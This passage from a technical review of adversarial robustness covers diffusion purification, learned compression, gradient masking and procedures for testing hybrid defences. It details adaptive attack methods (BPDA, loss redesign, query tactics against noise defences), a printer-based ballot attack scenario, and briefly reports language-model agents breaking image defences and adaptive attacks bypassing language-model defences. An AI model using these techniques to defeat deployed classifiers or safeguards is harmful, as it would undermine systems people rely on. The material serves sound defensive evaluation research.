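AToP therefore raised the purifiers' scores by 13 to 14 points, and the GAN version scored 7.6 points above the adversarially trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, the autoencoder gained only 1.75 points. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, the GAN version reached 76.37% robust accuracy and 91.99% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

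The comparison between the purifiers is more reliable than the comparison with adversarial training. Unlike the adversarially trained classifier, all the purifiers make random choices. Lee and Kim's PGD attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by almost 17 points more than AutoAttack did with the same kind of gradients. A drop half as large would eliminate AToP's lead. The fine-tuning also used FGSM, so it carries the risks of one-step training described earlier, and the masks and noise make each gradient even less reliable.

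Training on adversarial examples can also make the purifier perform worse on clean images. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) raises this objection to AToP and proposes an adversarially guided diffusion model instead. That model still needs a stronger test, because guidance was what made GDMP fail under surrogate gradients.

### Results on unseen attacks

The main promise of purification is protection against new attacks. Nie and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack under two norms and StAdv, which slightly shifts pixel positions instead of changing pixel values directly.

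| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The adversarially trained networks did poorly against types of attack they had not trained on. Perceptual adversarial training, which limits attacks by how different the image looks rather than by a standard norm, gave more even results. DiffPure scored highest in every column without training on any attack. However, it was tested with the same adjoint gradients that led to an overestimate of its ℓ∞ robustness, so its true accuracy in all three columns could be much lower.

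Lee and Kim provide better evidence for the ℓ2 norm. The table gives the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Each adversarially trained network was trained for the norm in its column.

| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 63.38% | 78.80% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 79.45% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82% | 83.59% |

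Against ℓ2 attacks, DiffPure matched adversarial training, and the newer purifier did better. The earlier noise calculation helps explain the difference between the norms. At t* = 0.075, an ℓ2 attack of 0.5 can move the noisy image by only about four standard deviations, compared with ten for the ℓ∞ attack at t* = 0.1. Purification therefore seems to carry over to small ℓ2 attacks, although the purifiers were not trained for them. It offers less protection when the attacker can spread a larger total change over the image.

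AToP also helped against attacks in a norm it was not trained on. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on FGSM examples, which are ℓ∞ attacks, raised accuracy under ℓ2 AutoAttack (ε = 0.5) from 45.12% to 65.43%. Lin and colleagues argue that the random noise and masks damage any kind of perturbation and so stop the purifier from specialising in FGSM. The gain is encouraging, but the evidence for it again depends on AutoAttack.

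### The cost of classifying an image

Adversarial training is expensive once, during training, while purification adds work for every image. Nie and colleagues measured the time for a single image on one GPU:

| Dataset and classifier | No purification | DiffPure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, t* = 0.1 | 0.055 s | 10.56 s | 190 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, t* = 0.15 | 0.062 s | 17.14 s | 276 times |

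They concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time use. Lee and Kim's purifier needs even more computation. It uses ten runs of 620 denoising steps for each ImageNet image, or 6,200 passes through the diffusion model. *Keep It Real* measured more than an hour for 100 images on a consumer GPU, compared with half a second for the classifier alone. Faster diffusion models would reduce the computation needed to run the defence, but also the computation needed to attack it.

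### Learned compression and the test with random gradients

Learned compression is a much faster way to regenerate an image. A neural encoder reduces the image to a compact code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. Developers can train such a model for low distortion, which keeps each reconstruction close to its original, or for realism, which makes the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A decoder trained for realism fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the code has lost the original detail.

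*Keep It Real* tested whether realism makes these models robust or only masks their gradients. The table compares two of them in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 8/255. Hyperprior is designed for low distortion, and the version of CRDR shown here is designed for high realism.

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 27.16% | 57.36% |
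| PGD through the whole system | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 3.18% | 50.77% |
| BPDA with a U-Net | 0.02% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior shows clear gradient masking. An attack that used its gradients had no effect, while one that ignored the compression step lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. For CRDR, the attack that used exact gradients was the strongest in the table, so its gradients contain useful information, although this doesn't prove that PGD finds all the adversarial examples.

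*Keep It Real* also tested whether Hyperprior's gradients were useful to an attacker, by replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector and running PGD for 400 steps on 5,000 images. If the real gradient had helped the attack, accuracy would have risen when it was replaced. Accuracy was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% with the random one. The real gradient was therefore no more useful than noise, so the high accuracy under PGD was not evidence of robustness.

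The same experiment increased the number of steps and the size of the budget for CRDR:

| Defence | Budget | 10 steps | 50 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, low realism | 4/255 | 16.24% | 9.38% | 7.68% |
| CRDR, high realism | 4/255 | 36.10% | 23.30% | 19.22% |
| CRDR, low realism | 8/255 | 8.56% | 3.12% | 1.52% |
| CRDR, high realism | 8/255 | 24.36% | 10.86% | 6.46% |

At 16/255, accuracy fell to 1.30% after 400 steps with the high-realism version of CRDR but was still 77.84% with Hyperprior. A sufficiently large budget should defeat any classifier, as it did with CRDR but not with Hyperprior. *Keep It Real* also plotted the loss around attacked images and found it about equally uneven for both versions of CRDR. Greater realism therefore didn't seem to add masking, and the high-realism version's lead of 11.5 points at 4/255 after 400 steps is probably at least partly genuine.

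The remaining robustness is small. *Keep It Real* describes CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers because it scored 35.88% at 4/255, but that attack used only ten steps. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy was 19.22%, well below the 33.20% the paper lists for an early adversarially trained ResNet-50. CRDR's advantage is speed, since compression and classification together take only four times as long as classification alone.

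Repeating the compression can also mask the gradients. An ordinary classifier behind 50 rounds of JPEG had 67.92% accuracy when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attack computed its gradients through one round and the defence still applied 50. The extra rounds had made the gradients worse without removing the adversarial examples.

*Keep It Real* finally placed high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. All of them lost accuracy at every budget tested:

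| Attack budget | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) | Mean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 4/255 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 8/255 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

The losses under attack are two to three times as large as those on clean images, so lost image detail alone is unlikely to explain them. *Keep It Real* suggests that compression may remove features that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers have adapted too closely to clean images and PGD noise, but it does not establish which explanation is correct. Any masking by CRDR would make the combined systems look better than they are, so the true losses may be larger.

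## How to test a combined defence

A convincing test of a hybrid defence compares it with adversarial training alone and attacks the complete system with an attack designed for it. Many of the defences described so far looked strong because their developers had left out one of these steps. A full test has five steps:

1. State the threat model.
2. Train the same network with adversarial training alone, using the same data and compute, and measure its robust accuracy.
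3. Remove each added part in turn and measure again.
4. Attack the whole pipeline.
5. Look for signs of gradient masking, and return to step 4 if any appear.

### Stating the threat model

In white-box tests of randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the network, its weights and the defence, but not the random choices the defence would make next. They also kept to the perturbation budget stated in each defence's paper. An attacker with a larger budget can often fool a network with changes that people still can't see, but such an attack doesn't refute a claim about the smaller budget.

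The threat model should also specify whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, so developers of defences should report results against untargeted attacks. Because a network can resist targeted attacks but fail against untargeted ones, the use of random targets in the feature-denoising experiments left their results uncertain.

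A pixel budget may make no sense for other kinds of data. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review of attacks on systems that detect malicious network traffic, notes that traffic features depend on one another and have fixed types and ranges. FGSM breaks these constraints by putting fractions into features that can only be 0 or 1. If a feature records whether a connection used encryption, a value of 0.001 describes traffic that cannot exist. A real attacker can't produce that value but may be able to send extra packets, which could change other features by far more than ε.

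The robustness a classifier needs also depends on its use. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In their threat model, a dishonest printer alters the empty bubbles so that they still look empty to a person but the classifier detects a mark.

In one worked example, a candidate trails by two points and 12% of voters leave the race blank. Every ballot carries an altered bubble for the trailing candidate, and the attack works on 10% of them. Blank ballots give that candidate 1.2 points. On ballots for the leader, the machine sometimes finds two votes and warns the voter. If 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses about 1.2 points. Together these shifts exceed the two-point margin, so the trailing candidate wins even though the classifier resists the attack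 on 90% of ballots.

### The baseline and the removal tests

The baseline should have the same architecture, training data and compute as the hybrid. If the extra component adds parameters or runs the network several times per image, a larger plain network is a fairer baseline. The feature-denoising experiments used null blocks for this purpose.

Removing parts one at a time shows where a gain comes from. Suppose adversarial training alone scores 50% accuracy under attack, and a hybrid that adds a denoiser and random resizing scores 57%. The hybrid scores 56% without the denoiser and 51% without the resizing. Nearly all of the gain depends on the resizing, which also makes gradients noisy, so the developer should strengthen the attack on the resizing before claiming any improvement.

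Developers can switch off a component in the trained network to measure its effect at inference. Retraining without the component also measures its effect on training, including any weakening of the inner attack, which generates the adversarial training examples. Thermometer encoding had to be tested by retraining, because the network's first layer could not take ordinary pixels as input and the weak inner attack had already affected the weights.

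Each version of the defence needs its own attack, since settings that work on one may fail on another. The tester should also test the full system with adversarial examples made on the simpler versions. If these fool it more often than examples made on the full system itself, the added part is interfering with the attack.

Measuring a small gain reliably takes many test images. Suppose a hybrid and a baseline classify the same 1,000 attacked images and disagree on 60, of which the hybrid gets 35 right and the baseline 25. The hybrid leads by one percentage point, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Retraining the systems can change the scores further.

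### The study of thirteen defences

Papers on defences rarely included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether this had made the results reliable. They chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, to cover a range of ideas. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues used their own attacks to substantially lower the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of an undefended or otherwise comparable baseline.

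Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques, because BPDA, EOT and the other tools already existed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. All but one group replied, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

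The table gives the six lessons they drew and the number of defences to which they applied each one.

| Lesson | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, or a function close to it | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter most and target them | 6 |
| Change the attack's objective to make the search easier | 6 |
| Use a loss whose highest values really are successful attacks | 5 |
| Try different ways of optimising the loss, including ones without gradients | 5 |
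| Use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training | 3 |

The fourth lesson is that a bad loss can make even a perfect search fail. Suppose an attack must push a classifier's error margin above 0 and keep a detector's score below 1, and the tester maximises the margin minus the score. An image with a margin of 5 and a score of 3 gets 2, while an image with a margin of 0.5 and a score of 0.5 gets 0. The search therefore selects the first image, which the detector catches, over the second, which would succeed. Maximising the smaller of "margin" and "1 − score" avoids this, giving −2 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

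Changing the attack's objective also helped against detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the input until its features at some inner layer match that image's. The classifier then tends to output the other class, and a detector that examines the features detects little unusual.

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed. They chose the defences before knowing the results, and every one had passed peer review at a leading conference, so the failures are strong evidence that an adaptive attack by a defence's own developers is often inadequate. The thirteen were not chosen at random, so they do not give a failure rate for all defences. The failures also do not show that the underlying ideas are worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues said that some versions might improve robustness.

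### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the risk of badly chosen settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** APGD is a version of PGD that reduces its step size when progress slows and continues from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD.** This aims at several wrong classes in turn and uses a loss based on differences between logits.
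- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, treating the classifier as linear near the current image.
- **Square Attack.** This changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

The logit-based loss avoids a common form of masking. Its untargeted version, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

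DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z_{π₁} − z_{π₃})

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_{π₁} and z_{π₃} are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of (10, 4, 1) with the first class correct, the loss is −6/9, or −0.67. If a network multiplies all its logits by 20, the loss stays the same. An attack that uses cross-entropy, by contrast, then loses its gradient to rounding, as it did with defensive distillation.

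AutoAttack does not adapt to unusual components in a defence. MeanSparse appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under BPDA. AutoAttack was also the weakest attack in the tests of random transformations. Its version for randomised defences uses a fixed number of random draws, which may be too few. Developers should therefore report AutoAttack results as a minimum and add an attack designed for their defence.

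RobustBench limits its main leaderboards to networks that AutoAttack can test reasonably well. Entries should generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop at inference. The leaderboard's developers argue that breaking these rules usually makes attacks harder to run without making networks much more robust. The rules exclude most of the randomised defences and diffusion purifiers in this report, so their published scores have not had the same check as those of plain adversarially trained networks. A partly flat operator such as MeanSparse can still qualify, so RobustBench also records lower accuracies from adaptive attacks.

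### Five signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if an attack works properly. The table explains each one and adds a case from the earlier sections.

| Sign | Why it points to a failed attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it | Joint denoiser and classifier training: 93.99% accuracy under FGSM, 94.78% under PGD |
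| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | An attacker with full access can also run the black-box attack | Thermometer encoding: 67% under transfer, 80% under the white-box attack |
| An attack with no limit does not always succeed | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | Defense-GAN: 30% success without a limit |
| Random sampling finds examples that gradients miss | A useful gradient should work better than guessing | One-step training: a random first step raised errors from 26.6% to 64.8% |
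| A larger budget does not raise success | It permits every change that the smaller budget permits | Hyperprior: 78.72% accuracy at 8/255, 77.84% at 16/255 |

A finite budget is enough to test for the third sign. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all the grey images the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. Any higher accuracy at that budget means the attack has missed adversarial examples.

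For the fourth sign, Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget. The one-step example in the table is a milder version of this test, because it takes one random step and then a gradient step. Finding no adversarial examples by random sampling is weak evidence of robustness, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

When a sign appears, the tester knows that the reported robust accuracy is too high, but not by how much. Taking the worst result for each image across all the attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. The tester then has to find out why the main attack failed.

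### Why passing the checks proves nothing

The signs reveal disagreements between attacks, so they may not appear if every attack fails for the same reason. The k-Winners-Take-All network passed the check on black-box attacks, but a better white-box attack broke it almost completely. DRIFT passed the check on the budget, but averaging gradients over more draws lowered its accuracy by 19 points.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not identify every case of masking. They also noted that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack can succeed. Only a mathematical proof can show this, and only for the changes it covers.

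The signs can also be hard to interpret when the attack's loss differs from the final score. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector built as a spiking network, whose units send signals of 0 or 1. Their attack tried to lower the detector's total confidence, while the final score measured whether the detector found the right objects in the right places.

| Attack | Budget | Detections removed | Detection accuracy lost |
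|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The stronger attack reduced accuracy slightly less, which looks like obfuscated gradients. Kang and Baek reject that explanation, partly because taking more steps removed more detections, so the gradients must contain useful information. But the ten-step attack, which was designed to remove detections, removed far fewer at 8/255 than at 2/255, so it was probably not optimising its loss well at the larger budget. The detector is not robust in either case. If wrong detections are the main danger, the attack should use a loss that rewards them directly.

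Spiking networks raise a further problem because their threshold units have zero gradient almost everywhere. Training and attacks both use a surrogate gradient, a smooth replacement that is non-zero only when a unit's internal value is near its threshold. In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to keep more of these values outside that range. Without adversarial training, their networks reached 20.55% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.55% for the best earlier method they list. They also combined the method with adversarial training.

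Smaller surrogate gradients could mean that the network is less sensitive to changes, or only that the attacker's surrogate gives a gradient of zero for more of the network's units. A tester can distinguish these explanations by attacking the same trained network with wider surrogates. For a value 1.2 away from its threshold, a triangular surrogate with a half-width of 1 gives a gradient of zero, while one with a half-width of 2 gives 0.2. If accuracy falls sharply under the wider surrogate, gradient masking explains part of the original result.

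### Masking by accident

Gradients can disappear without any defence. Mahmood and colleagues found this in ordinarily trained ballot classifiers. When they ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that a ResNet-20 had classified correctly, the gradient on the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images.

The cause was the same rounding that had hidden the gradients in defensive distillation. For one image, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the computer rounded the probability of the wrong class to zero. Another image of the same class had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and left a usable gradient.

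Mahmood and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the difference between the two logits directly. The standard DLR loss needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator. The table compares APGD using this loss with APGD using cross-entropy. One training set contained only clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, while the other also contained ambiguous marks.

| Network and training images | Loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
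|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
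| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

Under cross-entropy, all three networks kept substantial accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker produce any image (the third sign), and two of them became more accurate as the budget grew (the fifth). But masking did not always hide a weakness at small budgets. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under both losses, so the result at that budget was right even though zero gradients had made the test invalid.

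In a hybrid, the same rounding could weaken the inner attack used in adversarial training. Developers can detect this by counting zero gradients during training. A random start alone may not help, because Mahmood and colleagues found that gradients could also be zero after the first step.

Mahmood and colleagues' tests on printed ballots also show why the attack should cover the whole pipeline. They passed the scanned bubbles through a denoising network before classification but used only the classifier to build the attacks. At 16/255, a small convolutional network misread every attacked empty bubble in digital form but none after printing and scanning. Either the printer or the denoiser may have removed the adversarial changes. If the denoiser did, the defence might fail against an attack that included the denoiser, which they suggest for future work.

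### Diagnostic tests

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) offers a more systematic way to detect a weak attack, by measuring what happens while it runs. The indicators include missing gradients, predictions that change between runs, and a loss that is still rising when the attack stops. Two others detect when the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails, and when an example fools the substitute model but not the real defence. Each indicator has a corresponding remedy, such as smoothing the gradients, averaging over random draws or taking more steps.

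Zimmermann and colleagues took a different approach in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They changed the network so that an adversarial example certainly existed, then checked whether the attack could find one:

1. Take a test image and generate altered copies within the perturbation budget.
2. Put most of the copies in one class and a few, near the edge of the budget, in another.
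3. Keep the defence and the network's features, but replace its last layer with a new one that separates these two classes.
4. Run the original attack from the test image and see whether it reaches the second class.

An attack that often fails this test is also likely to miss adversarial examples in the original network. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Running the test would have shown the developers that their evaluations were too weak before anyone else designed a better attack.

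Passing this test is also only a minimum requirement, because the new two-class problem may be easier than the original one and the test doesn't check whether the stated threat model is realistic. Developers can also replace the defence's gradient with random noise, as was done for learned compression, to see whether this weakens the attack.

### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack. The argument applies less clearly to a language-model agent, which can read a defence's code, form a hypothesis, write an attack and revise it if it fails.

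*AutoAdvExBench*, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether such agents can break image defences without human help. Some defences come from real research code, and others are simplified exercises with cleaner code. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

The gap suggests that much of the difficulty was in working with real research code, since many of the underlying attack techniques are the same. Even the lower success rate is evidence against the strongest reading of the claim by Tramèr and colleagues, because software did produce some working attacks, but it supports their narrower point that each defence needs its own attack. The figures probably understate what current agents can do, because they are from early 2025 and coding agents have improved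 greatly since then. An agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason that a person's failure is.

Language-model defences show the same pattern when re-evaluated. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences, although the original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero.

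### Intrusion detection with added noise

Developers of applied systems often test their defences less thoroughly than the procedure above requires. *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) combines adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation, which trains a network intrusion detector on copies of the data with random noise added. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had proposed this augmentation as a defence that takes almost no computation compared with generating adversarial examples, and reported that it made the loss change more smoothly.

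Roshan reports that FGSM lowered the detector's accuracy to 26.49% and the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered it to 49.61%. The defence raised these figures to 96.57% and 89.20%. The tests used values from 0.0001 to 0.0009 for both FGSM's ε and the Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence setting. The confidence setting controls how far past the decision boundary the attack tries to push an example and is not a perturbation budget. Values this small allow examples that barely cross the boundary.

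The abstract mentions no PGD attack. This is a serious gap because networks trained on FGSM examples can resist FGSM and fail completely against PGD. It also gives no result for adversarial training alone, so the contribution of the noise is unknown. A convincing test would generate new examples against the defended detector, use several steps and larger budgets, and keep every feature within values possible in real traffic. Without such a test, the high accuracy under FGSM could reflect a weak attack or examples that no attacker could send.

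### Traffic signs with voting and text recognition

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) combines random cropping, two classifiers and text recognition. The system does not use adversarial training, so it is a hybrid only in the looser sense of combining several defences. It first compares the label from an Inception v3 network with any words it can read on the sign. If it recognises the text, the label from the text takes priority. Otherwise, the system classifies eight random crops with Inception v3 and ten with a ResNet-152, then takes a vote.

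The paper describes the attacks as white-box, but they were built using only Inception v3, without the rest of the system. The table gives accuracy on 1,451 test images. The first three attacks used ε = 0.1, or about 26/255.

| Attack | Inception v3 alone | With random crops | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| FGSM | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| Momentum method | 10% | 53% | 87% |
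| PGD | 8% | 58% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13% | 89% | 89% |

Ten of the eighteen votes come from a network that the attacker ignored, so the results mostly measure how well the attacks transfer to the ResNet-152 and the text reader. Khan and colleagues also found that raising ε to 0.2 hardly reduced the full system's accuracy. This is the fifth sign of a failed attack, though they presented it as evidence of resilience.

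The evaluation lacks an attack on the full system. Both classifiers are differentiable, so an attacker could average gradients over them and over random crops. On signs with text, fooling the text reader might be enough, because the system uses the text reader's label whenever it differs from Inception v3's. Comparing the system with an adversarially trained Inception v3 would then show whether the extra networks are worth running.

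### A two-phase training and runtime framework

*Improving Security-Sensitive Deep Learning Models through Adversarial Training and Hybrid Defense Mechanisms* (Wen, Danso and Danso, 2025) combines defences during training and at inference. Training uses the TRADES loss and perturbations that gradually get larger. At inference, a detector flags images whose logits differ too much from those of clean images. The system then tries to remove the attack with an autoencoder or random noise, and combines the predictions of several models.

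They report 85.10% clean and 66.50% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 40% less computation than PGD training. On German traffic signs, they report 70.50% accuracy under FGSM and 57.80% under PGD. They list FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack as their tests, but do not say which attack the 66.50% CIFAR-10 figure refers to.

Wen and colleagues list their baseline, PGD adversarial training, at 65.41%. This is a reason for doubt, because it is well above the 58.09% that the best RobustBench entry without additional images reaches under AutoAttack. They trained their model for just five epochs, so a weak attack or a smaller budget is a more likely explanation than a large advance. Their defence also beats the baseline by only 1.1 points.

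They support that lead with a p-value of 0.012 and a 95% confidence interval from 65.10% to 67.90%. These statistics describe how much the score varies under the attacks used, but cannot account for a stronger attack, which could lower every measurement at once.

The text does not describe an attack through the detector, autoencoder and ensemble together, or an experiment that removes each part in turn. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that the models misclassify but whose logits stay close enough to normal to avoid detection. If the attack succeeds, the system never applies the autoencoder or the noise. Running this attack on both the full system and the same network with TRADES training alone would show whether the runtime measures add any robustness.

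## Whether gradient obfuscation is worth anything

Researchers largely agree that hiding a network's gradients does not remove its adversarial examples, but they disagree about whether it is still useful. Athalye and colleagues argue that it adds no robustness. The developers of several defences consider it useful against attackers who lack the network's weights, can send only a limited number of queries or cannot predict the defence's random choices. A third view is that a network can have both masked gradients and real robustness, so signs of masking invalidate a robustness measurement but do not show that the network has no robustness.

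### The case against any value

A classifier is robust on an image if no permitted change to the image makes it give a wrong answer. The time an attacker needs to find such a change does not affect whether one exists. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against an equally robust one, the extra time does not make the second defence more robust. They also consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations.

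Under Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle allows secrets that are hard to guess and easy to replace after a leak. A hidden preprocessing step is a poor secret because an attacker can try the common ones and the developer may have to retrain the classifier to change it. Athalye and colleagues accept that a developer may keep the weights secret, but they think that in a convincing threat model, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

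A defence's random choices look more like a key, because they change with every image, but they protect less well than a key does. Guo and colleagues, who proposed image quilting, called an attacker's lack of access to these choices "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". However, an adversarial example made for one random choice often works for others, and an attacker can target all of them together, whereas the wrong key to a good cipher reveals nothing.

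Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing, whose developers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". The attack succeeded on every image, even when success required the classifier to get the image wrong ten times out of ten. Under the same rule, activation pruning kept less than 10% accuracy.

### The case for slowing limited attackers

Attackers without the weights can still send images to a classifier and observe its outputs. Score-based attacks use the scores for each class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. Square Attack, the usual score-based test, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that reduce the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that score-based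 attacks can halve a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy within 100 queries.

A defender can make these comparisons unreliable by adding noise. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.02 and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who compares one answer before the change with one after it will be right only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 answers on each side raises this to 92%, but takes 200 queries instead of two. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of queries needed for the same accuracy.

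*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that adding even small noise to the input neutralised most query-based attacks. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the size of the attacker's trial changes, μ. When both were 0.01, an attack that estimates gradients from random changes almost never failed. Attackers can enlarge their trial changes to outweigh the noise, but this makes their estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 22.8% and 25.7%.

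Qin and colleagues also derived a bound on the number of queries, which grows in proportion to

(ν/μ + √2/2)²

The bound is 5.8 times its noise-free value when ν equals μ, and 14.7 times when ν is twice μ. However, it is an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs, so it doesn't prove that any attack needs that many. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, point out that a defender would need a lower bound.

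Qin and colleagues report that adding noise to an adversarially trained network improved accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1% while maintaining clean accuracy. Square Attack does not use the network's weights, so this result does not establish a gain against an attacker who has them and can average gradients over the noise.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

Chen and colleagues change the scores after classification instead of adding noise. Their defence, AAA, keeps the predicted label the same but divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the trend within each one. In its linear version with intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise and rejects a useful change.

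On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28 with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, while the best adversarially trained network tested kept 67.44%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, so the 13-point lead is not evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the weights. Under white-box PGD, the adversarially trained network would be far more accurate.

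An attacker can exploit the linear version by looking for changes that raise the displayed margin. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, which reverses the trend in only part of each interval. In 2026, two groups countered it with nearly the same tactic, alternating between lowering the displayed margin until progress stops and raising it until progress stops again.

Fu and colleagues tested this tactic on ImageNet with perturbations of about 12.75/255 and 2,500 queries per image. They also proposed Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which switches between a rising and a falling curve at many points within each interval. The table gives the accuracy of a RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, on images it had classified correctly before the attack.

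| Tactic added to Square Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accept some worse changes at a fixed rate | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accept worse changes less often over time | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

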